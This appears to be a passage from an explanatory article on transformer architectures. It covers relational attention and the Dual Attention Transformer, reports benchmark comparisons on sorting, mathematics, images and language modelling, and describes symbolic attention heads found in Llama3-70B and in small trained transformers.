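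The most relevant comparison with transformers used a sorting task, in which models had to put lists of 10 objects in order. The lists were drawn from 48 objects, each combining one of 4 values of a first attribute with one of 12 values of a second. The model with symbols had about 387,000 parameters and the transformer about 470,000. With training sets of 100 to 3,000 lists, the model with symbols needed far fewer examples than the transformer. A control model had the same design but used ordinary values instead of symbols where information entered the relational module. It also did much worse than the model with symbols, which is good evidence that the symbols made the difference.

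Altabaa and colleagues also trained both kinds of model first on 3,000 lists in which the first attribute had a different order, and then on the original task. The earlier training helped the model that uses symbols but not the transformer.

In these tasks, a model can work out the answer from the relations between objects alone, whereas a language model has to predict particular words. The paper's closest test to language used five kinds of mathematics problem, including solving equations and expanding polynomials, with two million training examples for each. A model that combined an ordinary encoder with a relational module was more accurate on all five than a transformer with about the same number of parameters. Symbolic attention helped the most, although it separates relations from features less strictly than the other versions.

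### Relational attention

Relational cross-attention uses the same score to choose a token and to describe its relation to the attending token. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, point out that the two tasks can call for different comparisons. A model might choose a word because it is nearby or grammatically connected, but need to represent how the two words are related in meaning.

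Their relational attention therefore uses one query and key to compute the attention weights and further sets of queries and keys to compute what the head passes on:

$$
\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\big(W_r\, r_{ij} + W_s\, s_j\big), \qquad
r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} (Q_1 x_i)\cdot(K_1 x_j)\\ \vdots\\ (Q_d x_i)\cdot(K_d x_j) \end{pmatrix}
$$

The vector $r_{ij}$ contains $d$ comparisons between the two tokens, each with its own learned matrices $Q$ and $K$. The symbol $s_j$ identifies which token the comparisons are about. The matrices $W_r$ and $W_s$ map $r_{ij}$ and $s_j$ to vectors of the same length so the head can add them. Later layers now receive the results of the comparisons, not just a word that matched.

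This removes the restriction behind the skip-trigram bugs. An ordinary head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" has to promote "mind" and "bay" in the same proportions in both cases. A relational head can have one comparison that equals 1 when "in" attends to "keep" and another that equals 1 when "at" attends to "keep". $W_r$ can convert the first into "mind" and the second into "bay", so the head promotes only the word that fits.

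However, relational attention doesn't guarantee that the comparisons leave out the features of individual words. The design makes relations easy to learn, but training determines whether the model uses it for them. If all attending tokens share some component and $Q_1$ uses only that component, then $Q_1 x_i$ is always the same, and the first comparison depends only on $x_j$, like one entry of an ordinary value. The smallest language model that Altabaa and Lafferty trained computed 64 comparisons per pair of tokens, the same as the number of entries in one of its ordinary values, although all relational heads in a layer shared the same 64.

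The full model, the Dual Attention Transformer, has both ordinary and relational heads in each layer. This lets it pass on both words and relations within a single layer, which the version with only symbols could not do.

#### Pictures and mathematics

Altabaa and Lafferty first tested their new design on small pictures of shapes in a grid. The model has to decide, for example, whether the shape at the top also occurs in the bottom row. The new design learned from fewer examples than ordinary transformers, especially on the hardest task, which asks whether two rows follow the same pattern. A model with only relational heads did slightly better than the mixed one, as expected when the answer depends only on which shapes match.

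The mixed model correctly classified 89.7 percent of the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 70.5 percent of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 86.4 and 68.8 percent for an ordinary transformer. It had about 15 percent fewer parameters. Using the same matrix for $Q$ and $K$, which makes the comparisons symmetric, made no significant difference. This suggests that one-way relations between image patches matter little for this task.

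The score on mathematics problems is the percentage of characters in the answers that the models got right. The table compares models with two and four layers. In each case, the ordinary transformer had wider layers and more parameters.

| Task | Ordinary, 2 layers | Dual attention, 2 layers | Ordinary, 4 layers | Dual attention, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving linear equations | 64.0 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 73.1 |
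| Adding polynomials | 84.5 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Expanding polynomials | 74.1 | 77.8 | 89.2 | 91.4 |

Most differences are between 1 and 4 points. The 20-point difference on linear equations is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary transformer got worse as it got deeper. This decline is more likely due to a problem with training the deeper model than a limit on what ordinary attention can represent.

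#### Language modelling

Altabaa and Lafferty also trained language models at three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Half of the heads in the new models were relational.

| Approximate size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, dual attention | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million parameters | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

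The models with relational heads had about 3 percent fewer parameters, so extra size can't explain the gain. But the gain shrinks as the models grow, perhaps because larger models have enough heads and layers to learn the same relations without relational heads. Relational attention also ran more slowly, because it lacked the specialised programs that make ordinary attention fast.

Altabaa and Lafferty examined some of the comparisons that one model had learned. One comparison in the first layer had large values for "model" paired with "state", "machine" and "mathematical". They conclude that the comparisons tend to encode relations of meaning, whereas ordinary attention scores typically follow position, syntax and punctuation. The examples are few, and ordinary scores can depend on meaning too, as they do in heads such as the one for countries and cities.

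### Later tests of relational attention

Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) independently tested the Dual Attention Transformer in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. They wrote their own version for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. After training on 10 million words, their best model with relational heads chose the grammatical sentence in 70.66 percent of the pairs in BLiMP, a test of English grammar, compared with 68.16 percent for the best ordinary transformer. The gains were largest for structural rules, such as subject-verb agreement and restrictions on where a question word can come from, and smaller for rules that depend on particular words.

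This fits the idea that passing on relations helps with grammar. But the two groups of models also differed in their feedforward layers and weight initialization, so attention may not account for the whole 2.5 points. Most settings had only three training runs.

The average score was highest, at 70.33 percent, when half of the 12 heads in each layer were relational, although the overall trend was downward as the share of relational heads increased. Each relational head replaces an ordinary one, so a model with too many may lose information about the words themselves.

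Brasoveanu and colleagues also compared full relational attention with a simpler version that passes on only symbols. When trained on 10 million words, the two did equally well on BLiMP. This contradicts an earlier experiment by Altabaa and Lafferty on children's stories, in which heads that passed on only symbols did no better than ordinary ones. The softmax may explain part of the disagreement. Brasoveanu and colleagues left it out of the simpler version, so the strength of each match reached the output, whereas Altabaa and Lafferty describe that version with a softmax.

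Symbols that depended only on position or distance did as well as symbolic attention, which uses the word's content. Two versions that based the symbols on each word's relations to its neighbours did worse, scoring 66.3 and 68.3 percent on BLiMP, compared with 69.3 percent for learned symbols for distance.

In one pair of models trained on 100 million words, full relational attention did better than the simpler version on six of seven tests, including BLiMP, where it scored 79.30 percent against 78.44. In another pair, the model with full relational attention became unstable during training and never recovered. The researchers' strongest entry used full relational attention and ranked 6th of 55 in the competition's 100-million-word track, but it was also much larger than the baseline model.

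In *Ask Self, Ask Others*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) similarly object that one attention score has to both express a relation and direct the flow of information. Their alternative computes a token's score for itself differently from its scores for earlier tokens. In models with 10 to 100 million parameters, it reached the final training loss of ordinary attention with 4.5 to 7.3 percent fewer training tokens. Later layers still receive only a weighted sum of projected word vectors, so this design changes where a token attends but does not pass on the relation.

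### Ordinary transformers can learn to use symbols

A transformer with ordinary values could do what relational cross-attention does if a head's values encoded a token's position but not its identity. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found heads in Llama3-70B that nearly do this.

One experiment tested a model on short patterns of randomly chosen words. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third with new words. It was right 95 percent of the time. Because the words were random, it could not rely on having seen them together before.

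To find the heads that represent the pattern, the researchers built pairs of prompts whose matching examples ended with the same word. That word repeated the first word of its example in one prompt (role A) and the second word in the other (role B). They then copied a head's output from one prompt to the other. If the model's answer changed to fit the other pattern, the head's output carried the word's role and not just the word.

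The model solves the task with three kinds of heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of an example to its earlier copy. Their outputs are similar for different words with the same role. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the two examples to predict the next role. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with this role in the unfinished example and copy it. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero.

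Retrieval heads and symbol abstraction heads use their projections in nearly opposite ways. Retrieval heads fit the popular account, since their queries and keys match on a word's role and their values pass on the word. Symbol abstraction heads use queries and keys to match on the word's identity. Yang and colleagues believe that the values in these heads carry the word's position in the example, which later layers need to represent the relation.

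The separation is not perfect, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads also contain some information about the particular word. These heads show that ordinary attention can pass on relations, but they don't refute the objection that it learns to do so inefficiently. Altabaa and colleagues had accepted that a transformer can learn such tasks from enough data, and Llama3-70B was trained on far more text than any of their models.

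#### Training with one shared projection

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. The models developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer. Unlike Llama3-70B, they had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they used a different method to apply the pattern to the new words.

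To test whether a model represented the role separately from the word, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream vectors at the third word, separately for many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the vector at that position in a new prompt. If the model uses a general representation of the role, its answer should switch to the one for the other pattern.

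The answer switched more often when the training data was more varied. When the model had just learned the task, the answer never switched with 50 different training words, switched 5 percent of the time with 100, and almost always switched with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 words from 5 to 95 percent. Models trained on few words could solve the task using statistics about particular words, but they developed the general representation if training continued long enough.

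The task did not require separate projections. With 10,000 words, a standard transformer and one that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values both switched their answers 100 percent of the time. A plain feedforward network without attention did too, but it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

The test is easier for the modified models than these figures suggest. Whether two words are the same is a symmetric relation, so making the attention scores symmetric does little harm here. A task that depended on which of two words is the subject would be much harder for a model with a shared matrix. The feedforward network also has no separate vector for each word, so the researchers had to change the vector for the whole prompt rather than only the part belonging to the third word.
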